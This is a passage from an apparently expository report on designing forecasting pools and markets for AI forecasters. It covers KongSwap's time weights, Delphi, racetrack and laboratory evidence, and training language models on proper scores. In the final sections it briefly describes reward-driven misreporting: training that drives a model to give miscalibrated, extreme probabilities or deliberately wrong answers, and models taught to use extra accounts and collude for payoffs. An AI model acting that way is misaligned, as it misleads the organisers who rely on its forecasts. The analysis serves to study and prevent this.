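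Foresight Arena's agents stake nothing, but in a pool with stakes, the organiser also has to penalise forecasters that never reveal. Otherwise an operator could commit 0.1 from one account and 0.9 from another, wait for news, and reveal only the better report. Confiscating the whole stake of an account that doesn't reveal removes the incentive to do this, because weighted scoring never takes more than the stake. The organiser can share the confiscated money among the other forecasters in proportion to their stakes, which keeps the budget balanced and gives nobody a reason to change their report.

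Stakes can leak information even when reports are sealed, since a large deposit suggests that a forecaster has found useful information. To prevent this, the organiser could take the same deposit from everyone and have each forecaster state its actual stake inside the sealed report.

Sealing forecasts doesn't make agents submit them earlier, though. The default language-model agent that Nechepurenko and Shuvalov supply runs its expensive forecasting step only when a round is within 600 seconds of its deadline, to use the latest information possible. The contest's scoring also favours waiting, because one of its two scores compares each forecast with the Polymarket price at the deadline. An agent that commits a day early is compared with a price that reflects an extra day of news.

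An organiser who needs forecasts sooner can set an earlier deadline or run a series of sealed pools on the same question. Pennock warns that a series would probably spread participants thinly, and that they would still wait until the end of each pool to enter. He suggests that closing each pool at a random time might reduce the waiting.

### KongSwap's reward for betting early

The cryptocurrency exchange KongSwap ran ordinary pari-mutuel pools on its prediction markets for about a month in 2025, then announced a version that pays more for early bets. It complained that late bettors who were right diluted the winnings of those who had been right earlier.

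In the new version, a bet placed at time t in a pool that stays open for a period T has the weight

0.1^(t/T)

which falls from 1 at the start to 0.1 at the close. Winners get their stakes back and share the losing stakes in proportion to stake times weight:

payout = stake + (stake × weight ÷ sum of stake × weight on the winning side) × losing stakes

In KongSwap's example, three winners stake 100 each in a pool of 450, so they share 150 in losing stakes. An ordinary pool would pay each of them 150. The last column below is calculated from the formula and isn't in KongSwap's announcement. It gives the lowest probability at which a small extra bet on the winning side would be worth making at that time, if the bettor correctly guessed the final pool.

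| Time of bet | Weight | Payout on 100 | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.000 | 204.0 | 0.49 |
| Halfway | 0.316 | 132.9 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 of the way through | 0.126 | 113.1 | 0.88 |

The refund matters because of the time weights. In an ordinary pool, returning winning stakes and sharing out the rest gives the same payouts as sharing out everything. But sharing out all 450 by time weight would pay the last winner only about 39, a loss of 61 despite a correct forecast.

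The break-even column shows a drawback of paying for early bets. A late bettor still risks its whole stake but can win only a small bonus, so it stays out unless it is nearly certain. If the 150 on the losing side all arrived at the start, then with a tenth of the time left, a bettor whose probability for the winning outcome was between 0.20 and 0.88 would not expect to profit from backing either side. An AI forecaster that then found evidence moving its probability from 0.5 to 0.8 would not bet, so the evidence would go unreported.

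The split of the money doesn't measure anyone's probability either. Two thirds of the stakes are on the winning side, and in an ordinary pool with the same totals, one more small bet would break even at a probability of two thirds. Here the break-even probability depends on when the bet arrives, so the same split could come from early bettors who thought the chance was about even or from late bettors who were almost sure.

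### Paying for speed instead of information

KongSwap's choice of 0.1 penalises waiting heavily. Suppose a bettor with one dollar starts with a forecast of 0.7 and will know the answer for certain halfway through the period. With the pool from the example, betting immediately gives an expected profit of 43 cents, while waiting to learn the answer and then betting on the right side gives 42 cents. The bettor therefore does slightly better by betting immediately, and the organiser gets an early bet that reflects only what the bettor knew at the start.

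The weights also allow a sure profit for a bettor who can guess the final totals. Suppose that at the start of the same pool, such a bettor puts 3 dollars on the outcome that later wins and 2 dollars on the other. The bettor makes about 1.10 dollars, and would have made about 99 cents if the other outcome had won. The 150 dollars on the other side still all arrived at the start, so the 2 dollars have the same weight as the rest of the money there. But the 3 dollars have about twice the average weight on their side. In an ordinary pool with the same totals and the same winner, these two bets would have lost about 50 cents.

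In general, a bettor at the very start can divide a small stake between the two sides so that it profits either way, provided that others bet later and the bettor can estimate how the money will finally be split. An ordinary pool offers no such profit. Software can be first on thousands of questions and can estimate the final split from a public market, so an organiser that used this formula with AI forecasters might find that many of the earliest bettors back both sides at once.

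Splitting a bet across accounts gains nothing, since payouts are proportional to stake for bets placed at the same time.

### Applying the weights to scored forecasts

An organiser that wants probabilities can combine the two ideas. The rule here is a construction for illustration and comes from neither KongSwap nor Lambert and colleagues. Multiply each stake by 0.1^(t/T) to get an *effective stake*, then apply weighted scoring to the effective stakes and return the rest:

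payoff = effective stake × (own score − average score, weighted by effective stakes)

The payoffs still sum to zero. Under fixed beliefs, honest reporting remains optimal for a given entry time, because a forecaster's report doesn't affect its effective stake. A late entrant gains less but also risks less, so it has no reason to stay out when its evidence is moderate.

Suppose A, B and C again report 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 and stake 1, 1 and 2 dollars, with A entering at the start of the period, B halfway through and C 90% of the way through. Their effective stakes are 1.00, 0.32 and 0.25 dollars. If the event happens, A gains 10.7 cents. It would have gained 3.1 cents if it had entered when C did, and 27.75 cents if there were no time weights. Early forecasters win their money from later ones, so shrinking late stakes also reduces what early forecasters can win. KongSwap avoids this by taking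 the whole stake from every loser, but this also drives late bettors away.

For a forecaster that is small relative to the pool, expected profit is roughly the product of its stake, weight and expected advantage. The weight falls by about 21% in each tenth of the pool's life, so waiting raises expected profit only while the expected advantage grows by more than about 26% per tenth. If the weight fell more slowly, the advantage would not need to grow as fast.

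| Final weight | Growth needed per tenth of the period | Growth needed over the whole period |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 26% | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 7% | 2 times |
| 0.9 | 1% | 1.1 times |

Under the steepest of these, a forecaster that starts with an expected advantage of 0.02 would need an advantage of 0.063 by the halfway point to justify waiting. If its advantage comes from research that takes a few hours, it should do the research and then enter. It may still wait if the decisive evidence arrives in the last week.

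All this assumes that the forecaster can't raise its stake to compensate for entering late. Staking 7.94 dollars 0.9 of the way through the period gives the same effective stake as 1 dollar at the start, and the other 6.94 dollars are never at risk. A rich operator can therefore cancel the discount by locking up extra money for a short time. To prevent this, the organiser has to limit each operator's total stake, which again requires knowing who owns each account.

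The same trick preserves the last entrant's sure profit in an open pool. An entrant at the close needs ten times the stake to collect the same amount, but none of that stake is at risk. Time weights therefore can't replace sealing. The organiser can use both, because a sealed commitment can carry a public timestamp. The organiser can then learn when each forecast arrived without showing it to anyone, and apply the right weight later.

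Closing the pool at a random time also discourages waiting. If the pool has a 21% chance of closing in each tenth of the period, a forecaster again needs its expected advantage to grow by 26% to justify waiting a tenth, and a bigger stake doesn't help if the pool has already closed. The organiser loses some forecasts this way, because only one pool in ten would stay open for the full period. It should also fix the closing time in advance and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of it, so that it can't close the pool when the forecasts suit it. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, an uncertain closing time leads some insiders to bet earlier and reveal part of what they know.

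### When entry times carry information

Time weights can also distort reports, even if nobody's stake depends on what they learn. Suppose a forecaster stakes 1 dollar at the start and believes the probability is 0.5, while the others will stake 3 dollars in total. If the event is going to happen, evidence appears early and the others enter halfway through the period, which makes their effective stakes 95 cents. If it isn't, they enter at 0.9 of the period, and their effective stakes are 38 cents.

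The first forecaster's score therefore counts for more if the event happens, with a multiplier of 0.49 instead of 0.27, and its most profitable report is 0.64. If the others staked 300 dollars in total, its most profitable report would be 0.504. As with ordinary weighted scoring, the distortion is a problem mainly for small pools and large participants, but here the timing of news is enough to cause it. Many questions have this pattern. For example, a company announces a merger as soon as it agrees to one, but the absence of a merger becomes clear only at the deadline.

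In a sealed pool, a leave-one-out baseline removes this distortion too, if the organiser is willing to cover a loss.

### Adding stakes and revising forecasts

A forecaster may want to stake 50 cents at the start on a report of 0.6, then another 50 cents halfway through, when it believes the probability is 0.8. The simplest approach is to treat each deposit as if it came from a separate account, with its own report and weight. As in the earlier analysis of splitting, each report affects only its own score, so a forecaster that has planned the amounts in advance does best by reporting its honest belief at the time of each deposit.

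If a forecaster decides later how much to add to its stake, its best early report can differ from its belief. Suppose its first deposit has an effective stake of 1 dollar and the others' effective stakes total 3 dollars. It will later learn the answer and add another effective dollar only if the answer is yes. The score on its first deposit then has a multiplier of 0.6 if the event happens and 0.75 if it doesn't. If its belief is 0.5, its best early report is 0.44. An organiser can prevent this by collecting each forecaster's full schedule of deposits at the start.

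Revising a forecast needs more careful rules than adding to a stake. If a revised forecast keeps its original time weight, every forecaster does best to enter a placeholder at the start and replace it just before the close, which makes the weights useless. If the revised forecast is weighted by its new entry time, a forecaster that revises halfway through loses 68% of its weight, so it will often keep a forecast it no longer believes.

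The organiser can instead score each report for the time it stood. With KongSwap's weights, the first half of the period carries 76% of the total weight and the second half 24%. If a forecaster reports 0.6 in the first half and 0.8 in the second, and the event happens, its overall score is

0.76 × 0.84 + 0.24 × 0.96 = 0.87

Each stretch of time then works like a separate weighted-score pool on the same question. If everyone keeps the same stake throughout, an early report affects only the early stretch, so a forecaster with fixed beliefs should enter at once, report honestly, and revise whenever it changes its mind. It no longer has to choose between entering early and waiting to be better informed. A forecaster that knows it is at an early disadvantage can join after the first stretch.

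This works only if revisions stay sealed. If the pool displayed every change, a program could recalculate the average within seconds and earn the sure profit for nearly the whole period. Visible early reports could also mislead rivals in later stretches. The organiser therefore gets a full history of each forecaster's beliefs, but only after the pool closes, unless the participants trust it to read the reports privately.

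### A price that depends on demand

Time weights fall as time passes, even if nobody has learned anything. Pennock's *dynamic pari-mutuel market* instead rewards early entry through prices. Bettors buy shares in an outcome, and the price of a share rises as people buy it, so someone who buys before others gets more shares for the same money. At the end, the holders of winning shares divide the pool equally per share, so those extra shares bring a larger payout if the outcome occurs.

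Lin and Chen, in *Gaming Dynamic Parimutuel Markets*, give a compact version. If traders hold y shares of yes and n shares of no, then

money in the pool = √(y² + n²)

price of a yes share = y ÷ √(y² + n²)

implied probability of yes = y² ÷ (y² + n²)

The forecasting platform Manifold Markets used the same cost function in an early betting system, according to Grugett in *A brief technical overview of Manifold Markets’ Dynamic Parimutuel (DPM) betting system*.

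Suppose the organiser starts the market with 100 shares on each side, which costs 141 dollars and gives an implied probability of 0.5. One trader buys 22.5 yes shares for 16.69 dollars, raising the probability to 0.6. A second trader then buys 77.5 yes shares for 65.49 dollars, raising it to 0.8. If the event happens, each yes share pays 1.118 dollars. The early trader makes a 51% profit and the later one 32%, whereas an ordinary pool would give both the same return.

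The organiser must supply some shares at the start because the price is undefined without them. Lin and Chen note that this subsidy can also attract traders who would stay out of a zero-sum bet.

Pennock considered two ways to pay the winners. The first refunds what they paid and divides only the losers' money among them, so a correct bet never loses money. But shares bought at different prices then have different values, which complicates resale. The second divides all the money equally among the winning shares, which makes resale simple. Under Pennock's price formula for the second method, someone who buys a correct share at a peak can lose money if the price later collapses and others buy in cheaply. Lin and Chen's version also divides all the money but avoids this problem, because a share never costs more than a dollar and a winning share pays at least a dollar.

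Traders can also sell before the outcome is known. An AI forecaster that finds evidence early can buy, wait for other traders to raise the price, and sell at a profit. In an ordinary pool, it would have to hold the bet until the end.

### Why early traders may still hold back

In this market, a trader that trades once should buy shares until the price equals a share's probability of winning multiplied by the payout the trader expects if it wins. That payout is 1 divided by the square root of the final implied probability, so it depends on what everyone else will learn.

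A trader with a belief of 0.7 should buy until the implied probability is 0.7 if it expects nobody to learn anything more. If it expects later traders to learn the answer, it should expect a winning share to pay only a dollar, because the final probability will be 1. It should then pay at most 70 cents, which corresponds to an implied probability of 0.49. In a market that starts at 0.5, a share already costs 71 cents, so the trader stays out. The market rewards early trading, but not enough to bring in a moderately informed forecaster that expects a perfectly informed one to follow.

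Lin and Chen also analysed when the first of two traders would mislead the second. If the market starts at 0.5 and each can trade once, there is an equilibrium in which the first trader never misrepresents its information, though it may choose not to trade. From some other starting probabilities, honesty is not an equilibrium. Yes shares may be cheap enough for the first trader to buy whether its clue points to yes or no. If its clue points to yes, it may buy fewer shares than it would if it were honest, so that the second trader thinks the clue points to no. If the second trader is misled, fewer people share the winnings.

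The first trader has more reason to mislead if it can trade again later. In Lin and Chen's example, the first trader's clue is right 60% of the time and the second's is right 80% of the time. When its clue points to yes, the first trader does better by trading as if the clue pointed to no, then trading again after the second has reacted.

### Delphi's markets for AI traders

Delphi is a prediction market built by Gensyn, a company that develops decentralised computing for AI. The Block's *a16z crypto-backed Gensyn launches Delphi, an AI-settled information markets platform* (2026) reported the launch on April 22, 2026. Anyone can create a market on Delphi and earn 1.5% of its trading volume once it settles successfully. AI models resolve each question, and AI agents can trade on the same terms as people.

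Gensyn's *Overview of LMSR Market Design for Delphi* (2025) described markets based on the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR), but *Building Delphi* explains why the company chose dynamic pari-mutuel pricing instead. With LMSR, somebody has to provide the initial money and often loses it. A platform can afford this for a few selected markets but not for thousands of obscure ones. Matching buyers with sellers also fails in obscure markets, because there may be nobody to trade with. A dynamic pari-mutuel market always offers a price and pays winners entirely from the pool. The creator can lose only part of its initial deposit and sometimes profits.

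Gensyn still uses LMSR. Its *On-Chain Methods* documents dynamic pari-mutuel pricing for the Delphi app and LMSR for a separate test network where agents compete. An agent can use the same commands on both, but its incentives differ because a winning LMSR share pays a fixed amount, whereas the value of a winning Delphi share depends on later trades.

The documentation also treats a price of 0.65 as an implied probability of about 65%, but under Lin and Chen's formulas that price would imply 42%. Delphi's contracts report price and implied probability separately, so an agent that needs the market's forecast should read the probability directly.

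Delphi rewards a trader for acting before its rivals, not simply for acting early. If an agent is the only one with a useful document and expects nobody else to find it before trading closes, the price won't rise while it waits, so it can hold off trading until the last minute. A time-weighted pool would penalize that delay. By contrast, agents that all read the same news feed have a strong reason to trade within seconds of each other. Gensyn's documentation advises traders to allow for price changes of 2–5% in an active market and 5% when speed matters.

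A market like this gives the organiser a usable running forecast, which a sealed pool can't, but it doesn't reveal each agent's probability. When an agent buys yes shares and pushes the implied probability from 0.5 to 0.6, it may believe the probability is 0.6, it may believe it is 0.8 and expect better-informed traders to follow, or it may have run out of money.

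## What happened in real pools

In theory, informed bettors will wait if they can watch a pool fill up, and they will bet sooner if late bets cost more. Racetracks provide good evidence for the first prediction. The closest test of the second is a set of laboratory experiments whose reported results do not include when people bet.

The laboratory, racetrack and blockchain pools described here pay winners a share of the pot. None uses weighted scores, so their results are evidence about timing and accuracy but don't test the proofs that honest reports are optimal.

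### Rising prices in the laboratory

In *Parimutuel Betting Markets as Information Aggregation Devices* (2003), Plott, Wit and Yang gave participants private clues and sold them betting tickets at a fixed price. The final odds combined much of what the participants knew, but some people appeared to bluff, and many waited until the last seconds to bet even though the pool closed at a random time. Random closing therefore doesn't reliably stop people from waiting, although a wider range of closing times might have worked better.

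Axelrod, Kulick and colleagues (2007), in *Design Improved Parimutuel-type Information Aggregation Mechanisms*, changed the rules to make waiting costly. They ran seven sessions with 9 to 19 Caltech undergraduates in each. A round worked as follows:

1. A computer picked one of six states, A to F, with equal probability.
2. Each participant privately received three letters. Each letter had a 1/3 chance of matching the true state and a 2/15 chance of being any particular wrong one.
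3. For two minutes, participants could buy tickets on any state. The price rose by one franc (the laboratory's currency) every second, from 90 to 210, and everyone could see how many tickets each state had sold.
4. Holders of winning tickets shared all the money spent, plus a bonus from the experimenters worth 5 or 10 dollars.

A participant with the letters AAB should have put the probability of A at 49%. One with three matching letters should have given that letter 76%, and one with three different letters should have given each of them 24%. But someone who saw everybody's letters would have picked the winner about 98% of the time in the rounds that Axelrod and colleagues ran only once.

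Every winning ticket paid the same amount, so early buyers gained by paying less. A franc spent at the end bought 43% as many tickets as a franc spent at the start, a much milder penalty than KongSwap's, where the figure was 10%. The penalty weakened as the round went on. Waiting 12 seconds raised the price by 13% at the start but by only 6% at the end, when people were probably most tempted to wait for others' bets.

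The bonus helped keep late bettors in the pool. Suppose participants buy 100 tickets at an average price of 150 francs, and 80 of those tickets win. Without a bonus, each winning ticket pays 187.5 francs, so someone who bought at 210 loses money on a correct bet. With the usual bonus of 9,000 francs, each winning ticket pays 300. An organiser that copied the price schedule but not the bonus could discourage people with late information from betting.

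Some rounds ran twice with the same letters and true state. The second round had its own pot, and participants saw the first round's final odds but not the true state. The table shows how often the state with the most tickets won.

| Type of round | Number of rounds | Favourite won |
|---|---|---|
| Run once | 48 | 71% |
| First of a pair | 42 | 64% |
| Second of a pair | 42 | 71% |

In the rounds run once, a participant with exactly two matching letters would have picked the winner only about 51% of the time. The pool therefore combined information that most individuals lacked, but it fell well short of the possible 98%. The few participants with three matching letters would have been right about 90% of the time, though the sample is too small to show that they beat the pool. The first rounds of the pairs did worse than the rounds run once partly because the letters happened to be less informative.

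The case for rising prices rests on a comparison with the earlier fixed-price pools. Axelrod and colleagues found that their rising-price pools ranked the winner higher, but the difference was statistically significant only for the second rounds, where the winner was always among the three states with the most tickets. The experiments also differed in their participants and in whether the closing time was fixed or random, so even a clear improvement could not be credited to the price schedule alone.

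Axelrod and colleagues also conclude that the cost of delay made the pool combine information faster, but their article gives no purchase times, so it doesn't show that people bet earlier. The evidence that repeating a round helps is somewhat better, because the same people had the same clues both times. Even so, the favourite won only three more of the 42 rounds on the second attempt, which could easily be luck.

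### Odds that overrate long shots

Pari-mutuel odds often make unlikely outcomes look more likely than they are, a pattern known as the *favourite–longshot bias*. For each group of states, the table compares the group's share of the tickets in the laboratory with how often a state in that group won.

| Rounds | States | Share of tickets | Won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run once, or first of a pair | Favourite | 62.8% | 67.8% |
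| Run once, or first of a pair | Three least popular | 10.4% | 3.3% |
| Second of a pair | Favourite | 72.8% | 71.4% |
| Second of a pair | Three least popular | 6.0% | 0% |

Some economists attribute the bias to people's tendency to overweight small probabilities. *Late Informed Betting and the Favourite-Longshot Bias* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2003) instead attributes it to informed bettors all betting at the last minute, so nobody can correct the odds once the final totals appear.

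If that is right, a second round should reduce the bias, because participants can act on what the first round's odds revealed. Axelrod and colleagues report that the bias disappeared, and they conclude that it came from bets placed before the odds had settled, not from human psychology. They have too little data for such a firm conclusion. Even if the three least popular states had a combined 6% chance of winning each second round, as their share of the tickets implied, there would be about a 7% chance that none of them won in 42 rounds. The result is therefore compatible both with accurate odds and with odds that still overrated long shots.

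AI forecasters might not show the bias at all if it arises because people overweight small probabilities. But if the cause is simultaneous betting on private information, even well-calibrated AI forecasters would produce it. In either case, the organiser can check past questions for the bias and correct the odds before publishing them.

### Forecasting sales and films

Intel used a pool with pari-mutuel features to forecast its own sales. Participants invested in possible sales figures and could own a small percentage of a likely outcome or a larger percentage of an unlikely one. The pattern of investments gave Intel a probability for each outcome.

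Jay Hopman of Intel described the early results in a 2007 article quoted in Midas Oracle's *INTEL BUSINESS CASE*. After about 18 months of pilots, the pool's forecasts were at least as accurate as the official ones, with up to 20% less error. In the longest series, six of eight forecasts were within 2.7% of actual sales, against a target of 5%. The official forecasts were already off by only a few percent, so a 20% improvement would have reduced an error of 4%, for example, to 3.2%.

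Hopman acknowledged that the two sets of forecasts weren't independent. If the pool's participants started from the official figure, the pool got credit for the planners' work. If the planners adjusted their figure after seeing the pool's, the comparison understated how much the pool helped. The economist Robin Hanson asked how many markets Intel had run, which price it had used for the comparison, and whether the people making each forecast could see the other.

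*A Parimutuel-like Mechanism from Information Aggregation* (2014), an academic study of the project, reported that the pool was more accurate than the official forecast 59% of the time at short horizons. The published version, *A Pari-Mutuel-Like Mechanism for Information Aggregation* by Gillen, Plott and Shum (2017), found that the pool was most accurate at short horizons and for direct sales channels, and that it was often better than the internal forecast.

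A 59% win rate is stronger evidence that the pool is better when it comes from more independent comparisons. If the two methods were equally good, the pool would win at least 59 of 100 independent comparisons about 4% of the time, and at least 23 of 39 about 17% of the time. Several forecasts of the same month's sales would provide less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts, because the same unexpected events affect them all. A win rate also doesn't measure the size of the errors, which matters more to a company deciding how many chips to make.

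Gillen and colleagues say that the pool's incentives encouraged people to reveal information promptly, but the pool's accuracy alone cannot confirm this. Hopman credited anonymity and incentives, but also the averaging of many opinions and the feedback on participants' earlier forecasts. Averaging would help even if nobody had anything at stake. To isolate the effect of the payout rule, Intel would have had to compare the pool with an average of unpaid forecasts from similar employees.

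Hopman noted that although Intel never published the names of participants or winners, everyone knew who they were. Employees who doubted an optimistic sales plan may therefore have hesitated to bet against it.

Court, Gillen and colleagues (2018) forecast opening-weekend box-office revenues with two mechanisms, Box-office Prophecy and Guess of Guesses. Guess of Guesses asks people to predict what others will guess, and is meant for situations where the organiser cannot reward accuracy. Its forecasts did well against actual revenues and included information missing from the other mechanism's forecasts. People can evidently produce useful forecasts without being paid for accuracy, so a useful forecast doesn't show that the payout rule made anyone honest.

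### Late betting in Japan and Finland

The evidence on timing is much stronger, because racetracks record how the odds move before a race. In *Are Final Market Prices Sufficient for Information Aggregation?*, Hanyu, Ishii and colleagues (2025) studied Japan Racing Association races from 2004 to 2023, using odds recorded roughly every five minutes and nearly 900,000 observations, each for one horse in one race. In a typical race, only about a quarter of the money was in the pool 20 minutes before the start, and nearly half arrived in the last five minutes.

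They then compared horses that had reached similar final odds in different ways. Horses whose odds fell late, after a surge of bets, tended to bring a higher return than horses whose odds had not moved. The table shows the extra return associated with a 10% fall.

| Period before the start | Extra return per 100 yen bet |
|---|---|
| Last 5 minutes | 3.4 yen |
| Last 10 minutes | 1.6 yen |
| Last 15 minutes | 0.9 yen |
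| Last 20 minutes | 0.6 yen |

The association weakens as the period lengthens because it comes from the final minutes. When Hanyu and colleagues looked at each five-minute interval separately, a fall more than five minutes before the start was not associated with higher returns. The timing theory predicts this pattern if bettors with good private information wait until the end.

Late bettors had a modest advantage over earlier ones. Hanyu and colleagues calculated that a bet spread across the horses in the same proportions as the money from the last five minutes would have made a profit in 5.4% of races, compared with 3.9% for a bet spread like the earlier money. The track kept 20% of the pool, so both groups lost on average. The payout formula and their figures imply that late bettors put a larger share of their money on the winner than earlier bettors did in about 52% of races, and a smaller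 share in about 45%.

Many kinds of people bet late, which may explain why late money's average advantage was small. Hanyu and colleagues found that late movements in the odds were less informative in races where an unusually large share of the money arrived late. They suggest that those races had more bettors who were poorly informed, but their data don't identify individual bettors.

Suhonen, Saastamoinen and colleagues (2018), in *Is timing everything in horse betting?*, followed individual customers on the online platform of Finland's betting monopoly and found that late bets with high stakes were more profitable than other bets. This is consistent with a small group of well-informed, well-funded bettors among those who bet late. The result is only relative, so these bets may still have lost money.

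Bettors without private information also have reason to wait. The South China Morning Post reports that online betting in Hong Kong has removed any urgency, so both large and small bettors hold back to see more reliable odds. When everyone does this, the odds become less reliable. In one race, the odds on two horses halved in the last couple of minutes. AI forecasters that can submit in milliseconds could have the same problem, with each waiting for stable odds that can't appear until the others have bet.

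A pool like KongSwap's uses time weights that give late money a smaller share of the winnings. If the organiser used the same weights to calculate its published forecast, it would discount late bets, which were the most informative in Japan. It should therefore combine the forecasts using separate weights based on past accuracy at each stage of betting.

### Computer teams at American racetracks

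American tracks offer a comparison between pools that admit fast software and pools that exclude it. Gramm and McKinney, in *Gramm-McKinney Study Shows Late CAW Activity in NY Pools is Growing*, looked at four winter seasons at Aqueduct, a New York racetrack. They measured the share of each pool that arrived in the final betting cycle, just before the pool closed. ("CAW" stands for computer-assisted wagering.)

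The most useful comparison is between two Pick Five pools, in which bettors try to name the winners of five races in a row. Both had the same minimum bet and 15% deduction, but the track barred computer teams from the later one.

| Pool | Computer teams | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late Pick Five | Barred | 2.2% | 9.4% |
| Early Pick Five | Allowed | 8.4% | 28.8% |
| Win | Restricted | 11.0% | 16.8% |
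| Exacta (first two, in order) | Allowed | 17.5% | 44.3% |
| Trifecta (first three, in order) | Allowed | 20.9% | 47.6% |

The gap between the two Pick Fives grew from 6.2 percentage points in 2022 to 23.0 in 2024, then narrowed to 19.4 in 2025. Gramm and McKinney use this gap to estimate that computer teams supply about a fifth of the money in the early pool. The estimate is approximate because some of the teams' bets arrive sooner, other people also bet late, and the two pools cover different races. The estimates for exactas and trifectas are rougher because who may place those bets is not the only way they differ from win bets.

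Rebates, as well as better information, contributed to the growth. Computer teams often receive rebates worth half of the track's deduction. Suppose a bet returns 90 cents on the dollar on average in a pool with a 24% deduction. An ordinary bettor loses 10 cents per dollar, but a team with a 12-cent rebate makes 2 cents. The teams can therefore profit from bets that would lose money for anyone without a rebate. An organiser that gave large AI operators a volume discount would attract the same kind of betting, and the extra stakes would make its participants seem better informed than they were.

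Trifecta betting also suggests that sealing a pool does not always prevent late bets. Nearly half of the trifecta money arrived in the final cycle, even though Gramm and McKinney do not include trifectas among the pools whose odds bettors can see. Bettors can see the win odds on the same horses, and computer teams use live odds to adjust their bets. Similarly, if an organiser seals a pool on a question that also has a public market price, AI forecasters can still gain by watching that price until the deadline.

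Early bettors lose out when the odds on their horse fall after they bet. TrueNicks' *Del Mar to Close Win Pools to CAW Two Minutes to Post* describes a horse at Del Mar in California whose odds fell from 18-1 to 6-1 in the final cycle in July 2025. The horse won, so someone who had bet a dollar expecting to win $18 won $6. The odds fell late on 40 of the winners at that meeting and rose late on 30. Without the same count for losing horses, those figures do not show how well informed the late bettors were.

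Del Mar responded by barring computer teams from betting in its win pool during the last two minutes, but it left exactas and other complex bets unrestricted. Before the change, about 15% of the win pool arrived in the final cycle. Such a rule gives other bettors time to respond, but computer teams can still wait until just before the cutoff, as the teams that stayed in New York do.

Exclusion may also cost the organiser money. At Aqueduct, the Late Pick Five consistently attracted less betting than the early one, even though its races were often better. Gramm and McKinney think this is probably because the computer teams were absent. A pool for AI forecasters can't exclude software, so it would need a deadline that applied to everyone, or sealed entry.

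### KongSwap's comparison of old and new pools

When KongSwap announced its time weights, it gave no figures on when people had bet in its ordinary pools or how accurate those pools had been. The announcement's worked example used invented participants, so it provides no evidence about how bettors would respond.

KongSwap's planned rollout would still allow a useful test, because pools created before the upgrade would keep the old rule and new ones would get time weights. An analyst with the transaction records could compare how much of the money arrived in each tenth of a pool's life under the two rules. The analyst would need similar questions in both groups, since news about a football match and news about a token's price arrive at different times. The analyst should also count the wallets that backed both sides at the start, because the formula can give such bettors a profit whatever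 the outcome.

More early money alone would not show that the change worked, because time weights could either bring in the same information sooner or attract early guesses and discourage people who learn something later. Comparing the accuracy of the old and new pools at several points, such as halfway through and just before the close, would help the analyst tell which happened. KongSwap could learn more by assigning weights at random, for example a final weight of 0.1 to half of its new pools and 0.9 to the other half.

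### Whether anyone's report matched their belief

None of the laboratory or racetrack studies measured honesty, because the bettors bought tickets and never stated a probability. In any pari-mutuel pool, the best purchase depends on both the odds and the buyer's belief. For example, a Caltech participant with the letters AAB, who puts A at 49% and D at 7.8%, should buy D if A has 40% of the tickets and D has 5%.

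An observer who saw that purchase could not tell whether the participant was following this reasoning, was bluffing, or liked long shots. The observer could not infer the motive from the final odds either, because different motives can lead to the same totals. Racetrack data are even harder to interpret because researchers don't know what the bettors believed.

The laboratory experiment came closest to testing honesty. The experimenters dealt the letters, so they knew what each participant would believe after combining them correctly. If they had also asked for a probability and paid for it by weighted score, they could have compared each report with the correct figure. They would have needed a control group with no incentive to misreport, because a participant who says 60% instead of 49% may be exaggerating deliberately or may have miscalculated. The comparison would be especially informative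 for small misreports, which weighted scoring barely penalises.

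## Testing whether AI forecasters respond as the theorems assume

The proofs that honest reporting is optimal assume a forecaster that holds a belief and chooses the report with the highest expected payoff. An AI forecaster is usually a language model run by an operator, and only the operator receives the money. The payoff can affect the model's reports through rewards during training, through changes the operator makes to earn more, or through a description in the prompt. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that these three routes work very differently.

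### Rewards during training

Training on a proper score generally improves forecasts. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained the open model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events, using five proper scores as the reward. On 965 new questions, every trained version had a lower average squared error than the original model's 0.186. The version trained on the Brier score did best, at 0.165.

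Honest reporting is optimal under all five scores, but training on them produced forecasters with different calibration. The average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies was 11.0 percentage points before training. It fell to 4.3 points after training on the logarithmic score, but only to 9.5 after training on a score that is most sensitive to reports near one half. The main comparison used one training run per score, so chance may explain some of the differences.

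The training algorithm can also undo the incentive to forecast honestly. A popular method called GRPO generates several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The standard version first divides the scores by their spread within the group. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, tested GRPO on simulated questions whose true probabilities they knew. Although the reward was a proper score, the model trained with the standard version learned to give the highest available probability whenever the true probability was above one half and the lowest whenever it was below. Without the division, the average calibration error was 0.2 percentage points instead of 24.

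Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, derived a formula that helps explain this. The division makes training aim for a distorted probability, in which each outcome's true probability is divided by the spread of scores under that outcome. Suppose the correct probability is 0.7 and the model's reports cluster around it. Brier scores then vary 7/3 times as much if the event doesn't happen as if it does, so training aims for

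(0.7 ÷ 3) ÷ (0.7 ÷ 3 + 0.3 ÷ 7) = 0.845

Once the reports cluster around 0.845, the target moves to 0.93 and then keeps moving towards 1. An organiser can ask operators whether their training includes this step.

Combining a proper score with another reward can also give a model a reason to answer wrongly. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) adds a proper score for the model's stated confidence to a reward for answering correctly. According to *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026), this provably encourages accurate and calibrated answers for a particular class of proper scores. The guarantee does not extend to the logarithmic score. If a correct answer earns one point, a model whose best answer has a 50% chance of being right earns an average of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 points by giving that answer and stating 50% confidence. It could get zero by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating zero confidence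 in it.

In all these experiments, the reward depended on the model's own output and the outcome. An operator that instead trained its model on a pool's payoffs could teach it to do whatever increases those payoffs, including using extra accounts and colluding.

### Money that goes to the operator

An operator that wants higher winnings can replace the model, rewrite its prompt or change its reports before submitting them. The theorems therefore apply to the operator and model together, and a test of the model alone can miss distortions the operator adds.

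Operators may also care when they get paid. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) shows that discounting later payments can make misreporting profitable even under a strictly proper score. Suppose a pool pays out immediately if a company announces a merger, but otherwise waits until the end of the year. If an operator values a dollar at the end of the year at 90 cents today and believes the probability is 0.5, its best report is

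0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.526

The organiser can prevent this by paying everyone on the same date whatever happens.

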